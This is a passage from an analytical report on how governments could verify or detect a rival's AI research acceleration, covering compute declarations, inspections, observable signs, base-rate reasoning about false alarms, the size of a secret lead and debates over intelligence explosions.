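Each state would declare its computing power by listing its chips and data centres. Brundage thinks others could check the list because few companies make advanced chips and their factories are enormously expensive. A state could also account for how it used most of its chips, reducing what he calls "dark compute" to an acceptable level.

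The total would show how much research a state could do, but not how fast it was progressing. A breakdown by activity would be more informative, because a sudden shift of chips from serving customers to running experiments could signal acceleration. A list of sites in one country would also miss chips rented abroad. According to IFP, the White House says the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand.

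If developers ran the same tests on every new model and shared the dated scores, a rival could see whether improvement was speeding up. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current tests mainly cover software engineering, and that models with higher scores may not make real research much faster. A company could also leave out its best internal model. IFP wants companies to disclose the gap between their internal and released models, but an outsider would still need to confirm that the model tested was the one the company was using.

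Reports on research automation address acceleration most directly. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computing power, and how much of the research budget is spent on capital such as computers. They also suggest randomised trials that compare people with AI. No single measure is reliable, but several together could be persuasive. If researchers were writing much less code, checking much more of it and spending far more on computing than on wages, AI would probably be doing a large share of the work.

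Even then, a company may need more automation just to maintain its old pace, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

IFP finds that American law requires very little disclosure of this kind. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to publish safety frameworks covering internal models, but they require nothing specific to research automation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department about catastrophic risks from internal use. Because the reports would be confidential, they could inform the US government without revealing anything to the Chinese government.

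Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect some figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. This would protect trade secrets, but industry totals could hide the company that mattered most. If one developer were working at five times its old pace and four others had not sped up, the average would be only 1.8 times the old pace.

Brundage proposes advance notice of major releases and significant improvements in capability. Governments could extend this to any training run above a certain size. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of long-range missile launches, but each could already detect the other's launches. Training runs are harder to detect because a rival would have to distinguish them from a data centre's other work.

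A size threshold would also miss the small experiments that make up much of AI research. And it would go out of date quickly, since IFP estimates that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. In 2024 the American government used emergency powers to collect information privately from developers and proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but never finalised it.

An evaluator embedded in a company can ask why an experiment failed, read internal messages and notice when staff stop doing a job themselves. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to place its own staff inside AI developers. That would help the US government, but the Chinese government would have little reason to trust an American agency or nonprofit, such as METR. Evaluators from a third country might be more acceptable to both sides, though each company would still control what the evaluators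 could see and publish.

Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff as further checks. Neither needs new technology, and both become more useful as more people know the secret. They could fail if only a few loyal employees were involved, and automated research might reduce the number of people who need to know.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that giving inspectors physical access can often make up for immature verification technology. Inspectors could count chips, check how the machines are connected and compare electricity use with a state's declaration. To learn how fast research was moving, however, they would also need to examine code and results, and Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse this. Brundage suggests starting with reciprocal visits to research facilities,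 with safeguards for trade secrets. Those visits might build trust, but a host could easily choose what to show.

Hardware could help inspectors check how a data centre is being used. Devices attached to the data centre could measure its power use or record the data passing between chips. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips did. An inspector could also rerun a small sample of the work on trusted computers to see whether the results matched the log.

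Power use can help distinguish training a model from running one, because training tends to produce large, coordinated peaks. IFP says it is unclear whether this would still work if a developer tried to disguise its training. Research acceleration is also hard to detect this way because AI agents doing research are models that have already finished training, so their power use may look much like that of a chatbot answering customers.

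States could learn much more from chip logs, but Baker and colleagues warn that they might not trust the chips' suppliers and might have to replace insecure chips. China would have particular reason to distrust chips designed in America. IFP suggests using a trusted AI system to examine confidential work, report only whether the work broke an agreement, and then wipe its own memory, though a developer might be able to trick such a system. IFP says that by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification for AI.

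Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, are still hopeful. They outline a plausible way around every obstacle they identified and recommend several independent checks, so that a cheater would have to evade all of them. But they expect states to be able to evade the hardware-based checks until researchers make substantial progress. Their proposals also cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

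### Checking a claim that research has doubled in speed

Suppose an American developer, with Washington's permission, tells Beijing that AI has doubled the speed of its research. Beijing may suspect that the company is exaggerating to impress investors. More dangerously, it may suspect that the speedup is fivefold and the company has disclosed only part of it.

The two sides first have to agree on what has doubled, which could be the amount of code, the progress in software or the overall improvement in models.

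Suppose they agree to measure overall improvement. The developer gives an evaluator dated copies of its internal models, and the evaluator runs the same unpublished tests on all of them. Scores rose by 10 points in the year before the speed-up and by another 10 in the last six months. If the points represent equal amounts of progress, the rate of improvement has doubled, but the developer still has to show that it didn't simply add chips faster.

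The evidence also has to show that AI caused the speed-up. Beijing would care because a speed-up from AI could grow as the AI improves, while one from a single better training method might not last. To test the cause, the developer could randomly assign similar research tasks to staff working with or without AI. Such a trial would cover only particular tasks, so the evaluator would also need records showing whether faster work on them had shortened whole projects.

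The developer's records might be false. Suppose the developer has logged 1,000 experiments and falsified the records of 50. An evaluator who reran 50 experiments chosen at random would find at least one false record more than nine times in ten. If the developer had falsified only the record of one important experiment, the chance of finding it would be 5%. Rerunning logged experiments would not reveal any that the developer had left out of the log.

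The evaluator therefore also needs to account for the chips. If the developer has 100,000 chips and its records show how 95% of them were used, the other 5,000 are still enough for a project of the size that Baker and colleagues want their checks to catch.

Some invented probabilities show how much each kind of evidence might help. Beijing initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the true speed-up is far larger than the developer says. The developer's records look consistent, as would those of 80% of honest developers and 60% of dishonest ones, so Beijing's estimate falls only to 24%. The developer then accounts for nearly all its chips, which 90% of honest developers could do but only 30% of dishonest ones, and the estimate falls to about 10%.

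If Beijing used the 22% threshold for attack from the earlier example of war between two states, the records alone would not prevent an attack, but accounting for the chips would. This assumes that Beijing would tolerate a doubled pace, but a claim of doubling might alarm it even if it fully believed the claim.

The check would also take time. If it lasted 11 weeks, as METR's did at Anthropic, a developer working at double speed would meanwhile make as much progress as it used to make in 22 weeks. Beijing would therefore need continuing access to know whether the claim was still true.

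## How much of a rival's acceleration can be seen

A government that can't send inspectors has to judge a rival's AI research from what it can observe or steal. If it relies on threats of sabotage, it has to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones before it attacks. Even if it chooses to wait and make itself resilient, it has to notice a dangerous project early enough to respond.

### Signs available without consent

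Some signs track the size of an AI programme and others track the pace of its research. The last column covers the case in which AI takes over the research, running on chips the developer already has.

| Sign | What it mostly tracks | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, power and construction | Size | Nothing at first |
| Published models | Pace, after a delay | Faster improvement, once the developer releases the results |
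| Papers | What the developer is willing to share | Perhaps fewer papers |
| Hiring and researchers' movements | Size and plans | Perhaps fewer junior staff |
| Prices and usage | Efficiency and demand | Perhaps less capacity for customers |
| Espionage | Pace, if the spy reaches the right records | Internal test scores and work logs |

Data centres are the easiest part of a programme to find. According to The Washington Times (2025), the intelligence company Strider and a partner organisation published the addresses, computing capacity and operating status of China's 207 AI data centres. They also investigated one about 30 yards under water.

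The chips inside are harder to count. In January 2025 the head of an AI company claimed that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Three sources told Reuters that the number was far lower (NDTV, *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*). A count inside China would also miss the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad.

Even a perfect count of a rival's chips could miss an acceleration in its AI research. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up, so a foreign analyst who had measured all of Anthropic's data centres might have noticed nothing unusual. A developer with a working self-improvement loop would probably want more chips eventually, but the loop might have been running for months by the time new data centres appeared.

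Published models are better evidence of pace because analysts can test them and see how quickly scores rise from one model to the next. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate leading Chinese models. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so CAISI can run these models on its own servers.

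The main weakness of this evidence is the delay before a model is released. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai, a developer in Beijing, releases a new model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. Chinese analysts who test American models are therefore seeing older work than American analysts who test Chinese ones.

Rapid improvement doesn't prove that research has accelerated either. A developer that relied on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, could improve quickly without automating any research. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese developers deny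 that their progress depends on it.

A halt in publication can be a sign of secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists no longer published on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were working on it in secret. A similar halt would be weaker evidence today, because American AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons.

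Job advertisements and staff lists mostly show how big a developer is and what it plans to work on. Outsiders may also look at them too late. For example, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examined DeepSeek's staff three months after the company became famous. Automation makes hiring harder to interpret, since a company that stops recruiting junior engineers may have given their work to AI or may be short of money. Researchers who change employers know much more, but their knowledge soon goes out of date.

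A low price can be a sign of efficient methods, but it may only mean that a company is willing to lose money. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI offers Kimi K3 for much less than the premium models it competes with. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes a price war in a Chinese market with more than 1,100 language models, which could lead companies to sell at a loss.

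Usage mainly reflects demand. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Fireworks alone processes over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. It also says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the model that alarmed Washington in 2025.

A sudden shortage of capacity for customers would deserve more attention, because the developer might have moved its chips to research, though it might also have lost some chips. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that Z.ai had allegedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. An American analyst who saw only the delay could have mistaken it for a sign of a secret project.

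Of these methods, only espionage can directly reveal the pace of unreleased research, and even then the resulting estimate may be vague. METR had Anthropic's cooperation and could still only estimate the company's speed-up within a wide range. A spy with a few stolen documents would probably be less certain.

### The surprise of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The company claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's comparable model, o1, on several tests, and that its models had cost far less to develop than American ones. On 27 January, Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value (Mok, *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*). The Trump administration also appeared surprised (Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*).

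Little is publicly known about what American officials knew beforehand of DeepSeek's achievements. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, notes that much of the intelligence agencies' work is secret. It cites reports that some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the autumn of 2024. Yet senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The article infers that the agencies had not warned them. This is plausible but unproven, because policymakers might also have overlooked a warning.

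Officials had a good estimate of when a competitor would match OpenAI's first reasoning model. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said that before releasing the model, the company told officials, including some on the National Security Council, that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up about five months later. According to The Washington Times, OpenAI was surprised that the first company to catch up was Chinese.

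There had been public clues. In 2023, Chinese media had published admiring profiles of DeepSeek that described its pursuit of AGI and its new 1,950-square-metre office. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about the company several times. DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, ran China's largest scheme for subsidising AI developers' computing costs. But these clues are easier to notice in hindsight. An analyst in 2023 would have had to pick DeepSeek out of a large number of ambitious Chinese start-ups, many of which never produced anything like R1.

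DeepSeek released the R1 model itself, and the evidence described here doesn't show that AI did much of the research, so R1 was not a clear case of hidden acceleration. More worryingly, it shows that a government can miss an advance even when the developer is fairly open about its work.

Outsiders also disagreed afterwards about what they had missed. DeepSeek said it had spent $5.58 million on computing power, but sceptical experts thought the real figure was much higher. Analysts had underestimated DeepSeek's methods if the company was right, and may have underestimated its hardware if the sceptics were.

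### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Kimi K3 caused another surprise in July 2026. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world shortly after its release, but newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times. British and American testing bodies found K3 significantly weaker than the latest leading models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

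Most measurements put Chinese models between four and nine months behind American ones. Epoch AI finds an average gap of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April, was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, released in June, was about as capable as an OpenAI model released six months earlier. On cyber tasks alone, it was about four months behind.

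The gap may have grown since then. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter American rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation. The article also cites a gap of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 as though it covered general capability, but that figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and applies only to cyber tasks.

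Some estimates of the gap are much smaller. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months for models with published weights from any country. Mint reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which Chinese models trail by only 3%, based on scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic on one benchmark. A small difference in scores can represent many months of work, particularly on a test where most leading models do well.

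In CAISI's results, the gap between models varied widely with the choice of test. DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a set of mathematics competition problems, but on a private test of rewriting software in a different programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and OpenAI's 78%. GLM-5.2 later scored 42% on that private test, about half the score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro seemed to be only two months behind.

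Release delays add another error to estimates of the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that released Chinese models are seven months behind released American ones. If the American developers hold their models back for three months and the Chinese developers release theirs at once, the real gap is about ten months.

### The observability objection to MAIM

Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that rivals can't observe each other well enough to make MAIM reliable, using R1 as an example. He described two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project. Or American spies might overlook a new kind of model, and China would reach superintelligence before anyone tried to stop it.

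Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. Governments may concentrate on chips, computing power and data centres, although new algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from less data can matter just as much. Progress may come too suddenly for intelligence agencies to identify and respond to. Research takes place at many companies and sites, including at least a dozen laboratories building frontier AI in the United States, and no agency can watch them all closely. Finally, spying can provoke a conflict, because a spy who finds out how close a rival is to superintelligence may also find out how to build it.

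He expects China to have the easier task for now, because Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones. The models that Chinese companies publish partly offset this disadvantage for the United States.

Speed looks like a less serious problem than Arnold suggests, at least in its extreme form. He considers a leap that takes minutes, hours or days, whereas AI's share of the research at Anthropic has grown over months. The focus on hardware is a bigger problem because it can mislead a government even when progress is gradual. MIRI adds that developers can greatly improve a model after its main training, for example by giving it better tools. A spy who obtained early test results could therefore underestimate the finished system.

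Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They think MAIM would at least give states a reason to keep their projects visible, whereas an opaque race between heavily protected projects would cause more panic. Hendrycks has also written that a recursion carried out by thousands of AIs would be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage".

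A government needs better information to sabotage the right project than to protect its own data centres. If Washington overestimates Chinese progress, protecting its own industry wastes some money, but sabotaging a Chinese laboratory could start a war.

It is also unclear how a rival could recognize a recursion. Even if it counted a developer's AI agents, it would still have to find out how much people were directing them.

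### How often an alarm would be false

Suppose an intelligence agency is watching for secret sprints, which are programmes racing towards runaway self-improvement while disguised as ordinary ones. Only 5% of rival programmes are sprints. One warning sign, such as a sudden fall in the computing power available to customers, appears in 80% of sprints and 10% of ordinary programmes. A second, independent sign appears at the same rates.

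These would be the average results for 2,000 programmes:

| What the agency sees | Secret sprints | Ordinary programmes | Chance that a programme is a sprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| The first sign | 80 | 190 | about 30% |
| Both signs | 64 | 19 | about 77% |
| The first sign but not the second | 16 | 171 | about 9% |

The first sign detects most sprints, but seven in ten alarms are false because ordinary programmes are much more common. The 30% chance that an alarm indicates a sprint is still higher than the 22% threshold for attack in the earlier invented example. A government that applied that threshold after the first alarm would attack 270 programmes, 190 of which were harmless.

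A state that sees the first sign would usually do better to look for the second before attacking. With the payoffs from the earlier example, attacking at the first alarm is worth 5 and ignoring it is worth about 4.7. Waiting to see whether the second sign appears is worth about 5.4, provided that an attack would work just as well later. Attacking immediately is better only if the delay would reduce the value of an attack by more than about 1.4.

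A government that waits for both signs would miss the 36 of 100 sprints that never show both. It would also have to resist any pressure to act before a rival closes a hole in its network.

The second sign adds much less evidence if it has the same cause as the first. A chip shortage, for example, could make a developer both limit its customers and postpone a release. Suppose that, among programmes showing the first sign, the second appears in 90% of sprints and 60% of ordinary programmes. Seeing both would raise the chance of a sprint only to about 39%. Analysts who treated the signs as independent would estimate 77%.

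The result also depends heavily on how common sprints are, which no one knows. An analyst who thinks that 3% of programmes are sprints would put the chance that the rival is sprinting at about 20% after the first alarm, just below the threshold for attack. One who thinks the figure is 4% would put the chance at 25%, just above the threshold. Two analysts could therefore give a leader opposite advice because their initial guesses differed by one percentage point.

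### What better AI would do for detection and deception

AI could help an agency read far more papers, job advertisements and company records, and compare years of satellite images. Suppose this halved the false-alarm rate, so that the first sign appeared in only 5% of ordinary programmes. The agency would raise 95 false alarms rather than 190, and the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 30% to about 46%. Fewer harmless programmes would come under suspicion, but the government would have more reason to attack the ones that still did.

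Arnold worries that a state might also use AI to design false information that makes its progress look slower than it is. He thinks this would be a rational way to avoid sabotage, but that a rival who discovered the deception would have even more reason for alarm. An honest developer's records could also become less convincing if rivals suspected it of such deception.

Suppose deception halved the chance that a sprint would show the first sign, from 80% to 40%, while ordinary programmes still showed it 10% of the time. The agency would miss 60 of the 100 sprints at the first stage instead of 20. The chance that an alarm came from a sprint would be only about 17%, which is below the threshold for attack. But an agency that didn't know about the deception would still calculate 30%, and its government might attack. The agency would also be too confident that programmes without the sign were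 ordinary, because the chance that one of them was a sprint would have risen from about 1% to over 3%.

It is hard to say whether detection or deception would improve faster. A state with a large hidden lead might have an advantage, because it could use its unreleased models to conceal its progress from a rival with weaker ones. Developers of detection tools also have no confirmed secret sprints to learn from, so they can't easily measure how often their warnings would be right. Arnold points out that AI tools for inspections might arrive only after AI research has passed the most dangerous thresholds.

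Deception is likely to work best on evidence the developer controls, such as papers, job advertisements, release dates and reported usage. A large data centre and the electricity it uses would be harder to disguise. Better AI could therefore make governments' information about the pace of a rival's research even less reliable, while their information about the size of its programme stays fairly good.

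## How large a secret lead could grow

A developer whose pace is hard to see from outside could pull ahead for months before a rival government noticed. Its lead would depend on how much faster it was working and how long it kept the secret. If its research runs f times faster than before for T months, while the rival stays at the old pace, the lead grows by

(f − 1) × T months

Six months of hidden research at double speed would add six months to the lead, and six months at ten times the old speed would add 54 months. For comparison, about 54 months passed between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3 in mid-2020 and its full release of o1 in December 2024.

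The rival may be speeding up too. If the leader works at twice its old pace and the rival at one and a half times, the gap grows over six months by only three months of progress at the old pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic therefore can't show how much the company's lead over Chinese developers has grown.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that nothing slows the leader down or helps the rival. The invented figures below show how much that matters for a developer that speeds up tenfold and keeps it secret for six months:

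| What happens during the six months | Lead at the end, if the two sides started level |
|---|---|
| All progress runs at ten times the old pace | 54 months |
| Only software improves faster, and software used to supply half of all progress | 27 months |
| AI does nine tenths of the work ten times faster, but the rest takes as long as before | about 26 months |
| The extra speed halves every two months as the easy ideas run out | about 23 months |
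| The rival steals the latest model after four months but stays at its old pace | 18 months |

A hidden speed-up would probably involve only software, because new data centres are easy to see. But software research also needs chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, leaving 10% for final training runs. AI agents could easily propose experiments faster than the chips could run them.

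Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that recent improvements in training methods have helped most at large scale. If that continues, a developer with a fixed stock of chips will get less and less from each new method. It could keep accelerating by building more data centres, but that would make it easier to detect.

Secrecy also protects a lead. Followers normally learn by reading published papers and by training on the outputs of better models. A developer that keeps its best model inside the company gives them nothing new to copy, so they have to steal the model or discover the same methods themselves. A thief would still need enough chips to use the stolen model for research.

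### When a speed-up feeds itself

So far f has been a fixed number. In runaway self-improvement, f would keep rising, which requires each gain in AI ability to produce another gain at least as large.

Suppose a developer improves its AI by 10 points on some scale, and each improvement helps it find another 80% as large. The gains shrink and never total more than 50 points. If each improvement instead leads to another of the same size, progress continues at a steady 10 points a round. If each leads to one that is 20% larger, ten rounds add about 260 points and the gains are still growing.

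The length of each round of improvement also matters. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop by how much a better AI raises research productivity, how long the improvement takes to speed up research, and how quickly further progress gets harder. Some of the potential gain may be lost as developers evaluate, train and deploy the next system.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) finds that AI ability can't rise towards infinity by a fixed date if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, however large the gains are. Many mathematical models produce such a rise. Redesigning the software that lets a model use tools may take seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord thinks developers are very unlikely to get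 the time for the whole process close to zero.

For example, suppose the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. If rounds could keep getting shorter without limit, the developer would complete infinitely many within a year. If no round can take less than a month, the developer would complete four in the first year and twelve in the second. A rival that first checked after two years would therefore have missed sixteen rounds, compared with four if it had checked after one year.

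### The case for an explosion and the case against

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research group Forethought, 2025), which Rendall and colleagues draw on, describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. AI could improve its own software, design better chips, or help factories make more chips. Software matters most for a secret lead, because a developer can improve it without new factories. The other two could sustain progress after software reached its limits, but they would involve suppliers and construction that a rival could watch.

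William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think AI is likely to drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if developers keep scaling it without agreeing to slow down. That would be ten times the normal pace, though the estimate covers technology in general, not just AI research.

The philosopher David Thorstad is much more sceptical. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, considers the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow:

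- **Ideas get harder to find.** In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after inflation. By the 2000s, the figure was less than one.
- **A single bottleneck can slow everything.** Better hardware, for example, requires mines, factories and power supplies, which take time to build.
- **Physical limits get in the way.** Chips need energy and overheat, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
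- **More computing power brings smaller returns.** Exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather forecasting.

The last point depends partly on the choice of scale. Ord notes that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in a program's rating and exponential growth in its odds of beating a fixed opponent can describe the same results.

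Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove the other obstacles. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where even a better angler has to catch the difficult fish once the easy ones are gone. However, he accepts that diminishing returns may not be a great problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A lead could frighten a rival long before AI was thousands of times more intelligent than people, so his argument is much stronger against a runaway intelligence explosion than against a dangerous lead of a few years.

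Some defenders of the idea also make a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a draft paper shared on a forum, describes the hypothesis as the claim that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI can contribute to AI research, and argues that recent critics have dismissed it too quickly.

Ord's view lies between these positions. He thinks AI might shorten each round of research to about its minimum length. Progress would then continue at a fast but steady pace, and later level off. He believes even a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous and would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

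A rival would find the situation hardest to judge while research was still speeding up. If the pace rose steadily from twice to ten times the old one over six months, the lead would grow by 30 months, but only 9 of those would come in the first three months. In an extreme model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad criticises, intelligence takes 7.5 months to double but has grown a thousandfold 17.9 months after the start. A government that saw only the first half of either process could easily conclude that it had plenty of time.

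### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues published the most direct estimate in September 2026. They built a mathematical model of the loop using existing figures rather than running an experiment. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and the efficiency of training methods have each roughly tripled every year, so efficiency has risen in proportion to effort. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For the feedback loop between better models and more research to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, which they estimate requires about 15% more effort for every ECI point.

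There is almost no direct evidence on how much research effort a point adds. The researchers made a rough estimate from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when its effect on engineers' productivity was uncertain and perhaps close to zero. This implies a productivity gain of about 9% per point, so the researchers conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", though it seems to be getting stronger.

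On these figures, each gain yields a further gain a little over half as large, so the total is about 2.3 times the original gain. Feedback can therefore make research considerably faster without speeding it up indefinitely. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has about doubled is consistent with either a loop that settles at twice the old speed or one that is still accelerating.

The conclusion changes with fairly small changes in the inputs:

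| Assumption | Extra research effort per ECI point | Needed for the loop to sustain itself |
|---|---|---|
| The published estimate | 9% | 15% |
| Staff labour makes up only a third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
| Training efficiency improves tenfold a year, while research effort still triples | 9% | 7% |
| Productivity has since risen from 4 to 12 times its old level, with a gain of six ECI points | 20% | 15% |

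Cunningham and colleagues report estimates behind the second and third assumptions. The fourth assumption combines the 12-fold gain claimed by Anthropic staff with an invented gain in ECI points, and relies on two surveys being comparable, which they may not be. It shows how an average over many months can hide a recent increase. If labour again made up only a third of research effort, that 20% would fall to about 6%.

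Cunningham and colleagues say the engineers probably overstated their gains as well. The survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points measure the improvement up to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. The growth figures are also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, the threshold should be higher than 15%.

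Even perfect measurements might not settle the matter. Ord shows that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from returns over a limited period without strong assumptions about what comes next, because weak feedback may strengthen later and strong feedback may weaken. Thorstad similarly criticizes those who predict an explosion from a single period of fast progress. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report how long their rounds of improvement take.

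Other evidence from 2026 is also mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time in April, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. That suggests the models' research taste is improving, though choosing well between options is only part of research. IFP warns that even full automation might only continue the existing trend in AI capabilities.

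In an August 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power, which counts both chips and better methods, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. Both forecasts predate the 2026 evidence and may now be too low. Six months of hidden progress at triple the normal pace would add 12 months to a lead, which is enough to worry a rival but far from an intelligence explosion.

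### From better models to power

A developer could be years ahead in AI research before its country was any stronger. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production before anyone can use them. The delays below are rough judgements, not measurements:

| Kind of power | What has to happen once the model exists | Likely delay | What a rival might see |
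|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Operators find flaws and get into the target's networks | Weeks | Very little before an attack |
| Intelligence and military planning | Agencies connect the model to secret data and learn when to trust it | Months | Very little |
| New software for existing weapons | Armed forces test and install it | Months or longer | Some tests and exercises |
| New aircraft, missiles or submarines | Engineers test designs, factories build them and crews train | Years | Factories, tests and deployments |
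| A much larger economy | Companies reorganise, build and hire | Years | Output, trade and construction |

Military hardware can take more than a decade to develop and field. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first American squadron was ready for combat in 2015.

Suppose a weapon takes 48 months to develop: 12 for design and 36 for testing, production and training. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the weapon still takes about 37 months. A cyber operation might need five months to find software flaws and write tools to exploit them, and one month to get into the target. The same speed-up in the first stage cuts the total from six months to one and a half.

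Cyber operations are also likely to benefit early because software gives quick feedback. Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. An AI that finds a possible software flaw can test whether an attack works and try again, but it can't learn nearly as quickly whether a new submarine would survive a war. IFP says Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos brought a significant jump in cyber capabilities. In IFP's most worrying scenarios, such jumps happen weekly or even daily.

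A sudden lead in cyber capability is therefore most likely to surprise a rival. The leading state could read the rival's communications or disrupt its power grid before anyone had identified the new model. But cyber advantages often fade as victims repair their systems and defenders use AI to find the same flaws. A rival with secure nuclear forces could also still retaliate.

A cyber lead would last longer if the leader used it to stop the rival's AI research. While the rival is stopped, the lead grows by f × T months instead of (f − 1) × T. At double speed, six months of disruption would add 12 months to the lead rather than 6. At ten times the old speed, it would add 60 rather than 54, so sabotage adds proportionally more to the lead when the leader's own speed-up is modest.

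If Beijing discovered a secret American acceleration in AI research after a year, most of the resulting aircraft and missiles would still be unbuilt. Beijing would have time to respond to them, though perhaps less than it thought, because the Americans might already have several generations of designs waiting to be built. But American cyber operations could have begun months before the discovery.

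## When disclosure steadies a rival and when it alarms one

If Washington had told Beijing about such an acceleration when it began, Beijing would have had an extra year to prepare its defences or to attack.

Disclosing AI research can reassure a rival that wrongly suspects hidden acceleration, but if the suspicion is right, disclosure confirms it. Disclosure also leaves the commitment problem unsolved, because a record of a state's research today cannot constrain what that state does once it is stronger.

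Disclosure does the most good when suspicion is already high. In the earlier invented example, a government does better by attacking if it puts the chance that its rival is accelerating above about 22%. A government that starts at 30% would attack if it learned nothing more. If disclosure always reveals the truth, that government attacks only if its rival really is accelerating, which it considers 30% likely. A government that starts at 15% would not attack without disclosure, but disclosure gives it a reason to attack if its rival is accelerating, which it considers 15% likely.

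A state that is accelerating its AI research would rather keep that secret if its rival trusts it. Secrecy becomes difficult if states that aren't accelerating can easily prove it, because a state that offers no proof then looks guilty. But states also have innocent reasons to withhold proof, and much of the formal work on disclosure is about those reasons.

### Leaders and laggards

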